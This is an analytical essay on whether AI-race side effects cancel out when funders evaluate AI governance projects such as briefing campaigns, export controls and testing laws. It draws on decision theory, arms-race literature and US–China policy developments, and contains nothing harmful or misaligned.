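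If the Bayesian is right, the funder has a number for the race effect, but there is no reason it should be zero. Someone who finds the story about ambitious officials slightly more convincing might say minus 4, which makes the campaign worth 6 points. Someone who finds it much more convincing might say minus 12, which makes the campaign worth minus 2. Premise 2 holds only if the funder's best guess is zero after weighing the reasons. If it is only close to zero, the campaign may still be worth funding, but the funder can't value it at 10 points and rank it above a project worth 8 on that basis.

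Crisford (2026), in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, offers a way to reach an estimate close to zero. If we ask how much better one randomly chosen act is than another, we should treat positive and negative answers alike before looking at any evidence, so our starting estimate is zero. Crisford then assumes that large differences are very rare. An argument that would be about as easy to come up with if the true effect were zero should hardly change our estimate, whereas solid data should change it a lot. Crisford applies this separately to each part of an act's effects. With bednets, the evidence on malaria shifts the estimate, but speculation about the far future barely does.

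Whether a campaign looks good or bad can depend on how large we assume effects usually are. Suppose that true effects follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation s, and that an estimate x has an error with standard deviation e. The best guess is then x multiplied by s²/(s² + e²). Suppose also that we estimate a race effect of minus 30 with an error of 30, based on the argument about ambitious officials, and a direct benefit of plus 10 with an error of 3. If s is 3, the race effect shrinks to minus 0.3 and the benefit to 5, so the campaign has a net benefit of about 4.7 points. If s is 30, the race effect is minus 15 and the benefit is 9.9, so the campaign does about 5 points of net harm.

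An assumption strict enough to remove the race effect therefore also removes half of the direct benefit. Crisford's own assumption is far stricter, because it makes the typical difference between two acts about as large as the range of well-being one person might experience. If an AI catastrophe meant a billion deaths, 10 points would be worth a million lives in expectation. A funder who started from Crisford's assumption would need extraordinarily good evidence to believe in a benefit that large, and nobody has such evidence about a testing law.

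Crisford defends the assumption on practical grounds. A gambler with no memories, for example, might see 99 red balls drawn from a box of 100. If every combination of colours was equally likely at the start, the last ball is as likely to be blue as red. If simple patterns were more likely, it is almost certainly red. The gambler may see no reason in the evidence to prefer either starting point, but can learn from experience only under the second, and so decides to act as if it were true. A funder could likewise treat race effects as negligible for practical reasons. But that would be a policy for making decisions, whereas premise 2 is an estimate.

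### Does the lenient rule permit too much?

One can also accept credal sets and reject the rule for choosing with them. This was a common theme in August 2026, when the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it drew 76 essays and that none of them changed the judges' minds significantly. (DiGiovanni was one of the three judges.)

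Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that the rule is too sensitive to outliers. If a thousand assignments favour the campaign and one doesn't, the verdict switches from "better" to "can't say". He would rather say how preferable one option is to another. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of half their widths. On the widest range, the campaign's midpoint is 10 and half its width is 30, so it is preferable to doing nothing to degree one third. With 5 more points of benefit, the degree rises to one half, which fits the natural thought that a stronger law should make the campaign more preferable.

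This comes closer to saving the cancellation argument than anything else in the competition, because the midpoint of the race effects is zero and so adds nothing to the numerator. But the midpoint depends on where the range ends. If the worst reasonable estimate were minus 40 instead of minus 30, the midpoint would be minus 5 and the campaign's score would fall from about 0.33 to 0.14. Jesse Clifton, another of the judges, thought the boundaries of our beliefs are hopelessly fuzzy. If he is right, we can't know that the midpoint is zero, and premise 2 requires it to be.

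The winning essay, Thornley (2026), *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, raises a different objection, that the rule permits options that aren't best on *any* assignment. Suppose the funder can also support a second project with the same direct benefit as the campaign and exactly the opposite race effects. When the campaign is worth minus 20 points, the second project is worth plus 40, and vice versa. There is also a safe project worth 5 points on every assignment. Neither risky project beats the safe one on every assignment, so the rule permits the safe one. But if the funder tosses a coin to choose between the risky projects, the expected value is 10 points on every assignment, which is always better than the safe project's 5.

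Clifton called this a neat argument but disliked having to prefer the toss. Once the coin has landed, the funder has one risky project, which is no longer better than the safe one. Even if Thornley is right, the race effects cancel here only because the funder has found a second project that offsets the first. If the choice is between the campaign and nothing, each is best on some assignments, so Thornley's test rules out neither. In the comments, Thornley suggested choosing whichever such option looks best on the probabilities you would give if forced to name a number, which is a return to the best guess.

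According to DiGiovanni, David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen (another of the judges) suggested in 2020 that we can compare acts by simple rules of thumb instead of by their expected values. One such rule could be "Judge a project by its direct benefit". DiGiovanni replies that we would need some reason to think that the rule tends to favor acts that are actually better. For race effects, that would mean evidence that funders who ignored potentially large race effects had chosen well. A funder with that evidence could reasonably follow the rule, but still couldn't say that the expected race effect is zero.

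### Where must we suspend judgement?

A last group of critics accept that we should sometimes suspend judgement, but ask why we should do it here. Greaves herself points out that complex cluelessness is everywhere. Governments face it when deciding whether to go to war or raise taxes, and people face it when choosing a degree or deciding whether to give up caffeine. Most of us make these decisions without much anguish, and we would worry about someone who couldn't. She concludes that the anguish over charity may also be misplaced, or that her account of that anguish may be wrong.

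DiGiovanni answers a similar objection by saying that we should stop comparing two acts once the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Choosing a degree usually doesn't reach this threshold, but promoting the good of the whole universe is well past it.

Buhler doubts that it is so clear where the line falls. In Buhler's story, a train's stations are decisions, each a little less clear-cut than the last, and passengers should get off before their preferences become arbitrary. At the first stop, they only have to refrain from pressing a button that is certain to wipe out humanity. At the next, they can stop a superintelligent AI from *trying* to do so, which is slightly less obvious because people who survived the attempt might be more careful afterwards. A much later stop is trying to persuade the US government about nuclear risk. One experienced passenger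 always gets off long before that station but can't say exactly where she should. Buhler argues that nobody has ruled out realistic decisions on the safe side of the line, but doesn't claim to have found one.

A funder could put the campaign through the same series of cases. In the first, the officials have already heard every national-security argument about AI, and the rival will never learn of the briefings. The briefings then have hardly any race effect, and the campaign is worth roughly its 10 points. In the next case the rival finds out, and after that some of the officials are also hearing the argument for the first time. At some point the funder can no longer say whether the campaign is better than nothing. This exercise is useful because it shows which facts about the race matter most. But the race effect is close to zero in the early cases because the funder has removed its causes,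 so those cases don't support the idea that *unknown* race effects cancel.

West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, is more hopeful about finding out. West treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time: we may know the relevant facts but not have worked out everything that follows from them. On this model, we can estimate how much we are probably missing and keep thinking until it is small enough. This seems right for some race effects. With an hour's thought, the campaigners might have realized that a rival could get hold of their slides. The model is less convincing for what the rival's leaders privately intend, which no amount of thought will reveal. Even where more thought narrows the range, the range may narrow to minus 12 as easily as to zero.

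## Why even odds on the direction do not make the expected harm zero

Suppose the funder concludes, after careful thought, that the campaign is exactly as likely to intensify the race as to ease it. Premise 1 of the cancellation argument is then true. Premise 2 still doesn't follow, because an expected value depends on the sizes of the outcomes as well as their odds. If a fiercer race would do 40 points of harm and a calmer one only 20 points of good, even odds give an expected race effect of minus 10, which wipes out the campaign's direct benefit.

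A coin toss between minus 30 and plus 30 points has zero expected harm only because those figures assume equal changes in *risk*. At best, the funder has reason to think that the race is equally likely to become somewhat more or somewhat less intense, and equal changes in intensity need not change the risk equally.

### How risk rises with intensity

Suppose the intensity of the race is now 5 on some scale, and the chance of a catastrophe, in percent, is 0.4 times the square of the intensity. The chance is then 10 percent. Suppose also that a large project, perhaps an export control, is equally likely to raise the intensity to 6 or lower it to 4. The risk would be 14.4 percent at 6 and 6.4 percent at 4, which average 10.4 percent. The project therefore adds an average of 0.4 percentage points of risk. That is an expected harm of 40 points, four times the direct benefit of the testing-law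 campaign.

The campaign is a much smaller gamble. On this curve, a shift of d with even odds on its direction raises expected harm by 0.4 × d² percentage points, so halving the shift cuts the increase to a quarter. A race effect of 30 points corresponds to a shift of only about 0.075, which raises expected harm by about a quarter of a point. Curvature therefore matters for projects that might transform the race but hardly matters for one modest campaign.

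The curve could also bend the other way. If the risk is 4.47 times the square root of the intensity, it is again about 10 percent at an intensity of 5, but it is 10.95 percent at 6 and 8.94 percent at 4. The average of those two is about 9.94 percent, so the large project now gains about 5 points. In general, an even gamble raises the expected risk if each step up in intensity adds more risk than the step before, lowers it if each step adds less, and leaves it unchanged if the relationship is a straight line.

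One reason to expect the harmful shape is that racing may do damage in several ways that multiply each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that hurrying gives safety researchers less time with systems at each level of capability. If doubling the intensity of racing doubles both the number of dangerous systems and the chance that any one of them has an undiscovered flaw, the risk quadruples, growing with the square of the intensity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research.

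The main reason to expect the other shape is that a probability can't exceed 100 percent. When a catastrophe is already likely, making the race worse can raise its probability only a little, while calming the race can still lower it a lot.

Both shapes appear in economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The "takeoff period" begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan's assumption of a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from a published scenario, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate the real danger. The last two columns show how many percentage points of risk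 each step adds to the row above.

| Takeoff period | Share of computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe | Added risk per month saved | Added risk per percentage point of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 months | 0.06% | 6% | – | – |
| 55 months | 0.33% | 12% | 0.4 | 22 |
| 30 months | 7.7% | 47% | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| 18 months | 50% | 75% | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 14.6 months | 95% | 81% | 1.8 | 0.1 |

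If we measure the race's intensity by the share of computing power, each increase adds less risk than the last, so a project that is equally likely to raise or lower intensity by the same amount reduces expected risk. If we measure intensity in months saved, each month adds more risk than the last until the race is close to full speed, and after that each month adds less. A funder who thinks a project is equally likely to speed developers up by a month or delay them by one would therefore expect harm in a slow race and a small benefit in a very fast one.

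So the funder needs to know how intense the race already is and which quantity the project is equally likely to raise or lower. The quantity matters because, as in the wine-and-water puzzle, even odds on one scale aren't even odds on another.

Some projects change how far development gets before something stops it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models the same scenario, the monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 at the start of the takeoff period to 1.20 at the end. At that final rate, the chance of catastrophe within a month is about 70 percent. Because the hazard rises, if a treaty is going to halt development partway through, letting developers go a month further causes more expected harm than stopping them a month earlier prevents.

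Risk may also have a threshold. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms and a level of safety that improves steadily. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays below that level. Risk may jump when the firm crosses it, and then rises less and less steeply. For a race at the threshold, slowing down removes no risk and speeding up adds some, so an even gamble between the two raises the expected risk. Far above the threshold, the same gamble may lower it. I know of no measurement that confidently places the present race on such a curve, and a funder shouldn't treat a straight line as the safe assumption.

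### Starting a race and stopping one

The calculation so far assumes that a push in either direction lasts equally long. Suppose instead that if the briefings intensify the race, they do so permanently, but if they ease it, there is a 50 percent chance that something later undoes the improvement. The expected race effect is then half of minus 30 plus a quarter of 30, which is minus 7.5, and the campaign is worth 2.5 points instead of 10. If less than a third of the improvement survives on average, the campaign is worse than nothing. If escalations tend to fade and improvements last, the expected race effect is positive.

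The literature on arms races gives some reason to expect escalations to last longer. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) described how a state's efforts to make itself more secure tend to make others less secure. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that this is how states that want only security can still end up competing. Each responds to the other's precautions with more of its own. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera defines a spiral as a self-reinforcing conflict process.

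That alone doesn't show that races are easier to start than to stop, because restraint might reinforce itself too. The asymmetry arises because a state can begin to arm on its own, but to wind a race down it has to convince its rival that it means no harm. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can do this without endangering themselves only if defensive weapons look different from offensive ones and neither has the advantage. Advanced AI probably fails the first condition, since a system that finds flaws in software can help fix or exploit them.

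Companies face a similar problem. In Gan's model, one company slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone, and a voluntary pledge to go slowly wouldn't hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

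Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about restraint without a binding rule. Of the two simple strategies they compare, only racing is stable when the hazard is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. In between, both are stable, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from the shared strategy alone. A temporary push might then move the firms from racing to restraint, or from restraint to racing, and the change could last after the push ended. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, which is a reason to worry about projects that encourage secrecy.

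*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion. Normally, the more uncertain and irreversible an investment is, the better it is to wait. But if a catastrophe would hit both rivals whoever caused it, each faces that risk whether it goes first or lets the other go first, so the risk doesn't affect the choice. The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh seems to be about whether holding back makes anyone safer. In their model it does, because a leader that pauses gives safety time to catch up. If the rival will build the same dangerous system a month later, there is much less reason to pause.

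*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence from a laboratory game. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. If governments react the same way, one side speeding up would make the other less careful. But the game was deliberately simple, and its players didn't have diplomats or years to think.

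But people have stopped or avoided many races. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a 1985 article, uses 19th- and 20th-century arms races that did not end in war to examine how states can wind such races down through unilateral steps, tacit bargaining or negotiation. The obstacles include bluffing, poor intelligence and misreading the other side's signals.

The restraint can also last for decades, though it can weaken eventually. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm armaments institute SIPRI, reports that the world's stock of nuclear warheads has generally fallen from year to year since the end of the cold war, to about 12,187 in January 2026. But SIPRI expects the decline to reverse soon, and New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

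Many successes at restraint involve technologies that nobody raced to build. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that people have held back for reasons of safety or ethics, including human cloning, geoengineering and some genetic research. Countries have largely avoided cloning people without any explicit agreement. Maas compiled a preliminary list of about 160 candidates for technologies that people delayed or abandoned, but cautioned that many needed much more analysis. These lists are good evidence against the idea that technology is unstoppable, but weaker evidence about stopping a race between rivals who already believe they are in one. They also leave out cases where restraint failed.

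Such beliefs may be mistaken, though. Grace's later *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) compares AI developers to cities hauling wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether each horse holds treasure or soldiers. It argues that people can race even when racing isn't in their interest. If that is true of AI, good information might calm the race quickly and permanently.

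A calmer race seems more likely to need upkeep than a fiercer one, but the evidence doesn't show how much more likely. A funder could reasonably take a few points off the estimate of plus 30 for this, unless that estimate already allows for the chance that the rivals fall out again.

### Projects go ahead when somebody likes them

Several funders may be able to pay for the same campaign. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can launch an initiative. Each makes an honest but randomly mistaken estimate of its value. If they all act on their own estimates, the initiative goes ahead whenever the most optimistic person likes it, so bad initiatives go ahead too often. The paper calls this the *unilateralist's curse*.

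Suppose the campaign is really worth minus 10 points and each funder's estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single funder has a 16 percent chance of mistaking the campaign for a good one. The chance that at least one funder makes this mistake is about 50 percent with four funders and 82 percent with ten, even if none of them is selfish or biased.

The curse also affects a funder who finds the odds exactly even. Suppose the race effect is either minus 30 or plus 30 points, and three other funders have already turned the campaign down. Each had an independent hunch about the race that is right 60 percent of the time, and declined because it suggested the campaign would intensify the race. The chance of three such hunches is 21.6 percent (0.6 cubed) if the campaign does intensify the race and 6.4 percent (0.4 cubed) if it eases it. A funder who started at even odds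 should therefore put the probability that the campaign intensifies the race at 77 percent, which makes the expected race effect about minus 16. With the 10 points from its other effects, the campaign is worth about minus 6.

The funder may not know who else has considered the project. Bostrom and colleagues suggest asking what it would be worth if one's own decision settled whether it happened. The funder's choice matters only if all the others decline, because otherwise the project goes ahead anyway. A careful bidder at an auction reasons the same way, since winning suggests that everyone else thought the item was worth less. In one version of their model, the threshold for going ahead with an initiative rises from about half a standard deviation with two potential backers to a full standard deviation with four.

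*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the curse afflicts people who fail to make this adjustment. A funder who uses the cancellation argument to set the race effect to zero has not made it, so the curse applies to them. The adjustment also has limits. Other funders may have declined because they were short of money, and if they had all accepted the cancellation argument themselves, their refusals would contain no information about the race.

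*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a different objection, that acting alone has mostly turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most people with access presumably thought it wrong. But they reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection may well be a good reason not to adopt a general rule of conformity, but three informed refusals are still evidence.

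The curse works in reverse when any member of a group can block an initiative, because one member's error is then enough to stop a good one. Suppose a treaty to slow the race needs five states to ratify it, and its benefit equals one standard deviation of the states' errors in estimating that benefit. Each state then has an 84 percent chance of correctly judging the treaty to be good, but the chance that all five do so is only 42 percent.

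A funder who chooses alone from a list of projects has a related problem. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that if we choose the option with the highest estimated value, we should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. A high estimate partly reflects a good project and partly a lucky error. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The project that looks best must have an error at least as large as that of the project that is best, whose error is zero on average.

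Suppose ten campaigns each have the same direct benefit of 10 points and a true race effect of zero. If the funder's estimates of the race effects have independent errors with a standard deviation of 15 points, the best-looking campaign will appear to ease the race by about 23 points on average. If all ten actually made the race 23 points worse, the best-looking one would seem roughly neutral. So it isn't reassuring when the most attractive project on the list seems as likely to ease the race as to worsen it.

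Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, finds the same overvaluation whenever someone chooses an uncertain project because its estimate clears a positive threshold, even if they aren't choosing from a list. Many grant decisions work this way. Even a funder who counts every race effect as zero gets proposals that campaigners chose because they thought those effects were good.

Selection makes the *estimate* too high, but it doesn't make the project worse, and a funder with any skill will still choose better projects than one who chooses at random. Smith and Winkler correct for this by pulling each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, as in the earlier calculation with a bell curve around zero. But Ben-Haim asks where that prior expectation comes from. If campaigns of this kind usually intensify races, the funder should pull the estimate towards a negative number.

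### Many projects with one framing

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the errors in the estimates are positively correlated. If every estimate is off by the same amount in the same direction, the best-looking project's estimate is no more inflated than the others. But shared errors don't average out, so someone who funds many projects can't count on the mistakes to cancel.

Suppose 25 campaigns each have a direct benefit of 10 points and a race effect that is equally likely to be minus 30 or plus 30. If the race effects are independent, they mostly offset one another. The portfolio is worth 250 points on average, with a standard deviation of 150 and about a 5 percent chance of doing net harm. Now suppose that all 25 campaigns present AI as a national-security matter, and that officials' response to this framing determines whether they all intensify the race or all ease it. The portfolio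 then does 500 points of net harm or 1,000 points of net good, with equal probability.

The race effects of real projects are probably partly correlated. If the correlation between any two is ρ, the standard deviation of the average race effect over n campaigns is 30 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With 25 campaigns, this is 6 points when ρ is 0, about 16 when ρ is 0.25, and 30 when ρ is 1. When ρ is 0.25, the standard deviation never falls below 15, however many campaigns the funder adds. Adding projects reduces it only if they differ in whatever might make them backfire.

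This changes the variance but not the expected value, which is 250 points in every case, so correlation alone is no objection to premise 2. A funder who cares only about expected value can ignore the correlation, but one who would hate to have made the race much worse may prefer a mixture of framings.

Correlation between campaigns changes the expected value if risk is curved. On the first curve, risk rises with the square of intensity. If each of the 25 campaigns independently shifts the intensity up or down by 0.075, the total expected loss from curvature is about 6 points. If they all shift it in the same direction, the intensity moves by almost 2, and the expected loss is about 141 points, more than half of the direct benefit. On the square-root curve, shared errors would bring a gain instead. So curvature can matter a great deal for a movement whose members all tell officials the same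 thing, even though it barely matters for a single campaign.

A shared framing can also change the expected value if it tends to push the race in one direction. Suppose each campaign that describes AI as a national-security matter makes the race worse by 5 points on average. Then 25 such campaigns make it worse by 125 points in expectation, whether or not their other effects are correlated. Mixing in other framings reduces this harm only if those framings have a better average effect, and judging that requires evidence about how officials respond.

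Correlation also matters for the advice a funder gets. Bostrom and colleagues note that a group's average judgement tends to be accurate when its members' errors are uncorrelated. If the three funders who declined the campaign all got their hunch from the same essay, their refusals should count as one refusal. The chance that the campaign intensifies the race is then 60 percent instead of 77, the expected race effect is minus 6, and the campaign is worth 4 points after all.

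## What is known about which way governance projects push

According to Premise 1 of the cancellation argument, a funder has no more reason to expect a governance project to intensify the race than to calm it. This may be false for some kinds of project.

Even modest evidence can change a funding decision. If the briefing campaign's race effect is either minus 30 or plus 30 points, the campaign stops being worth funding once the chance that it makes the race fiercer reaches two thirds. A funder who starts at even odds would reach that threshold after seeing evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if such campaigns intensify the race as if they ease it. A few good case studies might provide evidence that strong.

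Much of what people cite fails even this modest test. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That suggests there is a race, but we would expect the same figures whether governance work had fuelled the race, calmed a race that would otherwise have been worse, or made no difference. To estimate a project's race effect, we need some idea of what would have happened without it, and very little research tries to find out.

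### Warnings that recruit competitors

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy who later joined the AI company Anthropic, has worried for years that talk about powerful AI would draw people into the race. In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), he described two ways of looking at the problem: a *competition frame*, in which it matters most who builds transformative AI first, and a *caution frame*, in which the priority is that nobody builds it in a rush. Under the caution frame, AI systems with bad aims, or a scramble for power between countries that have advanced AI, could leave everyone worse off.

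Karnofsky expected people to drift towards the competition frame for poor reasons. Helping the good guys beat the bad guys is more exciting than avoiding an impersonal disaster, and people are overconfident about who the good guys are. Speeding up one country's AI also tends to be lucrative, while AI with aims of its own sounds like science fiction. Still, he took both frames seriously. He also pointed out that a cautious person might want one country to hurry now, so that it gets far enough ahead to take its time later.

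By 2023 Karnofsky had an explanation of how a warning about AI can backfire. Someone wants to convince a friend that AI could soon be very powerful and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. They start with the first claim because it is easier to understand and the second makes no sense without it. The friend accepts the first claim, never quite takes in the second, and rushes to make sure that the right people build powerful AI first. Karnofsky said he had seen this happen in several important cases but wouldn't name them. He was most worried about national-security officials, though he didn't think that raising awareness had done more harm than good overall.

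Suppose a campaign briefs 100 officials, and 60 come to believe that AI is powerful, but only 20 of those also understand that it could harm whoever builds it. The briefings have led 40 officials to favor competition and 20 to favor caution. If all 100 had already believed that AI was powerful, they could have learned only about the harm, and the same briefings would have led 20 to favor caution and none to favor competition. The possibility that briefings encourage competition was therefore a good reason for worry in 2021, but it is a weaker one in late 2026, when presidents discuss superintelligence at summits. It still applies to officials who haven't yet connected AI with a rival state.

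In one fairly well-documented case, a cautious idea turned into a competitive one. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (Cairo Review, 2025), Paul Triolo traces American export controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI by controlling the hardware it runs on. AI safety researchers popularised this as a way to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI, but Triolo writes that in 2021 and 2022 the focus moved to China in particular. Transformer, citing WIRED, attributes key work on the October 2022 controls to a handful of officials, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. Two of the think tanks that influenced the Biden administration's approach received money from Open Philanthropy.

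This looks like what Karnofsky feared, and some of the money came from the organisation he helped found. But Triolo and Transformer both set out to criticise the race narrative, so we shouldn't expect them to have looked as hard for warnings that led to restraint. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, under its new name, which if anything makes the criticism more credible. Triolo also gives equal weight, as a cause of the controls, to the popularity of "choke point technologies" among Washington officials, who might well have targeted AI chips even without the influence of people worried about extinction.

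Companies certainly came up with the China argument on their own. Transformer reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) One official decided that Altman was making a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would put American firms behind Chinese ones. OpenAI's later submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentions China more than 30 times. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, said that in Washington you can get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

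For a funder, this means one more briefing probably adds little to the race, because people with a lot to gain were going to promote it whatever campaigners did. But it also suggests that an audience in Washington will hear almost any claim about AI and national security as a claim about China.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) shows how hard it is to measure the effect of a message. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI would be militarily decisive, that the Chinese Communist Party would realize this, and that the United States should build trillion-dollar computing and energy infrastructure to stay ahead. Transformer describes the essay as widely read and reports that the investment fund Aschenbrenner started soon afterwards now manages over $1.5 billion, so some investors liked the thesis. But when the essay came out, the export controls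 were already almost two years old and senior Biden officials were already preoccupied with China. Transformer's article doesn't compare what officials believed before and after reading the essay, so we can't tell whether it changed their minds or gave them a better version of what they already thought.

Experiments could settle this, but the available ones are not very informative. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 survey of Americans, randomly assigned people to read different messages about an arms race. Most of the messages had little effect. The only sizeable effect was calming, with one message producing a 27 percent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI and making people more likely to see such investment as incompatible with cooperation.

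The 2025 forum post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a survey in which 42 members of a LessWrong chat group estimated how likely four kinds of US–China cooperation were. About half first imagined being the US president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. There was some sign that this raised their estimates. The result is barely evidence, because each group had only about 21 people, all from an online community that has discussed AI risk for years. Expecting leaders to cooperate is also different from wanting to cooperate.

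Neither experiment tested officials or followed up what participants did afterwards. The laboratory game in the last section is perhaps more relevant to a briefing that says the country is losing, because its players took more risks once they had fallen behind. But it didn't measure how many officials would conclude from a briefing about testing that their country is losing.

A reasonable guess is that a campaign that leads with national security has about a 60 percent chance of making the race worse. The chip controls and Karnofsky's story raise that estimate, while the old survey result and the fact that Washington is already full of race talk lower it. At 60 percent, the expected race effect is minus 6 points, and the campaign's net value is 4 points. For a campaign that focuses on how AI could harm the people who build it, even odds or slightly better seem fair. These are judgements,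 and someone who trusts Karnofsky's unnamed cases more than the survey could easily reach 70 percent for the national security campaign, which would make its expected effect a net harm.

### Export controls: time for whom?

An export control, as in the first section's example, can create time for caution or convince the rival that it is under attack. There is decent evidence about the size of the lead, but much less about how anyone uses it.

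In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in late 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander says that the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, which he equates to a lead of one to two years. The essay also reports projections by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. We can convert those projections into lead time by assuming that every further tenfold advantage is worth another one to two years.

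| Policy | Computing power added in 2026, US relative to China | Equivalent lead |
|---|---|---|
| Controls with no smuggling | 31 times | 18 months to 3 years |
| Controls with smuggling at the usual rate | 10 times | 1 to 2 years |
| Large sales of advanced chips to China | 1.7 times | 3 to 6 months |

The conversion is crude because it treats one year's additions as the whole stock, and it relies on forecasts. But if the forecasts are roughly right, even leaky controls add about 9 to 18 months of lead compared with selling the chips, which is a big effect by the standards of AI governance.

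Spending is also consistent with a large gap between the United States and China. Companies such as Google and Microsoft are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and Alexander sees no Chinese equivalent. Critics of the controls can point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released advanced models in late 2024 and early 2025, more than two years after the controls began. Triolo sees its rise as a sign that Chinese firms are hard to slow down. Alexander says that DeepSeek trained mainly on American chips, some stockpiled before the controls and some smuggled in since.

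Neither the spending gap nor DeepSeek's success settles whether the export controls work, because we can't observe what China would have done without them. Chinese companies might have built on the American scale if they could have bought chips freely from the American firm Nvidia, in which case the controls have held them back a great deal. Or they might have spent much less than American companies anyway. Triolo also mentions the efforts of Huawei, a Chinese technology company, to rebuild the country's chip supply chain. That may be a response to the controls, or the government may want self-sufficiency and would have pushed for it regardless. Alexander takes the second view and thinks China would both buy American chips and develop its own.

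Nobody in this dispute seems to deny that the controls encouraged some substitution. Alexander says that China accelerated its own chip development in response but will need a decade or more to catch up. If that's right, the controls slow China now but make it harder to slow later. Whether this calms the race overall depends a great deal on whether the dangerous systems arrive before the substitutes do.

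The weaker step in the "time for caution" story is the assumption that a country with more time will use it carefully. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on an alert system for AI incidents in September 2026, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. If the story were right, a comfortable lead should have made him more willing to accept them. One leader's attitude doesn't refute the story, since a later president could still use the lead to be careful, and Trump might have been even more reluctant with a smaller lead. But a funder who counts the extra months as months of extra care is assuming something that hasn't visibly happened yet.

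The controls may also increase hostility. Triolo argues that they have already cost hundreds of billions of dollars in disruption and led China to retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. The Next Web reported after the May 2026 summit in Beijing that rare-earth exports were still about half of what they had been before the restrictions. This is good evidence of a trade fight, but not of careless AI development. More frighteningly, Triolo claims that if Beijing thought American firms were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. That might be true, but four years of controls haven't tested it.

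Triolo also predicted that American policy would prevent an international safety regime. The record since then is mixed. On 16 November 2026 the United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips again, but this didn't stop the American and Chinese presidents from meeting in Shenzhen three days later and agreeing that AI should have some guardrails. Triolo could fairly reply that they agreed on nothing specific, which is roughly what one would expect from two governments that don't trust each other.

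China's AI policy offers further evidence against the idea that controls set off an all-out race. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's main blueprint for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would need. If the controls had convinced Beijing that it was in a race to AGI, we would expect to see such a mention or such a move. But China's position could change. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Alexander, calls China's lack of belief in AGI "an unstable parameter", because the Communist Party has often redirected money very quickly once it saw a strategic opportunity. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 does mention exploring paths to general AI, though cautiously.

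Export controls probably slow China's developers and probably make its government more suspicious, and no study estimates whether the net effect is to ease the race or intensify it. Even odds are therefore hard to improve on, and premise 1 may hold for export controls. Even so, this gives the funder little reason to ignore their effects, because they are large enough for the curvature of risk to matter, and the funder could be wrong by hundreds of points in either direction.

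### Testing and licensing rules

A testing law could intensify the race by slowing the country that adopts it, which would let the rival catch up and make both sides hurry. It could also ease the race by holding every domestic company to the same minimum standard. The first effect is the one that can be estimated.

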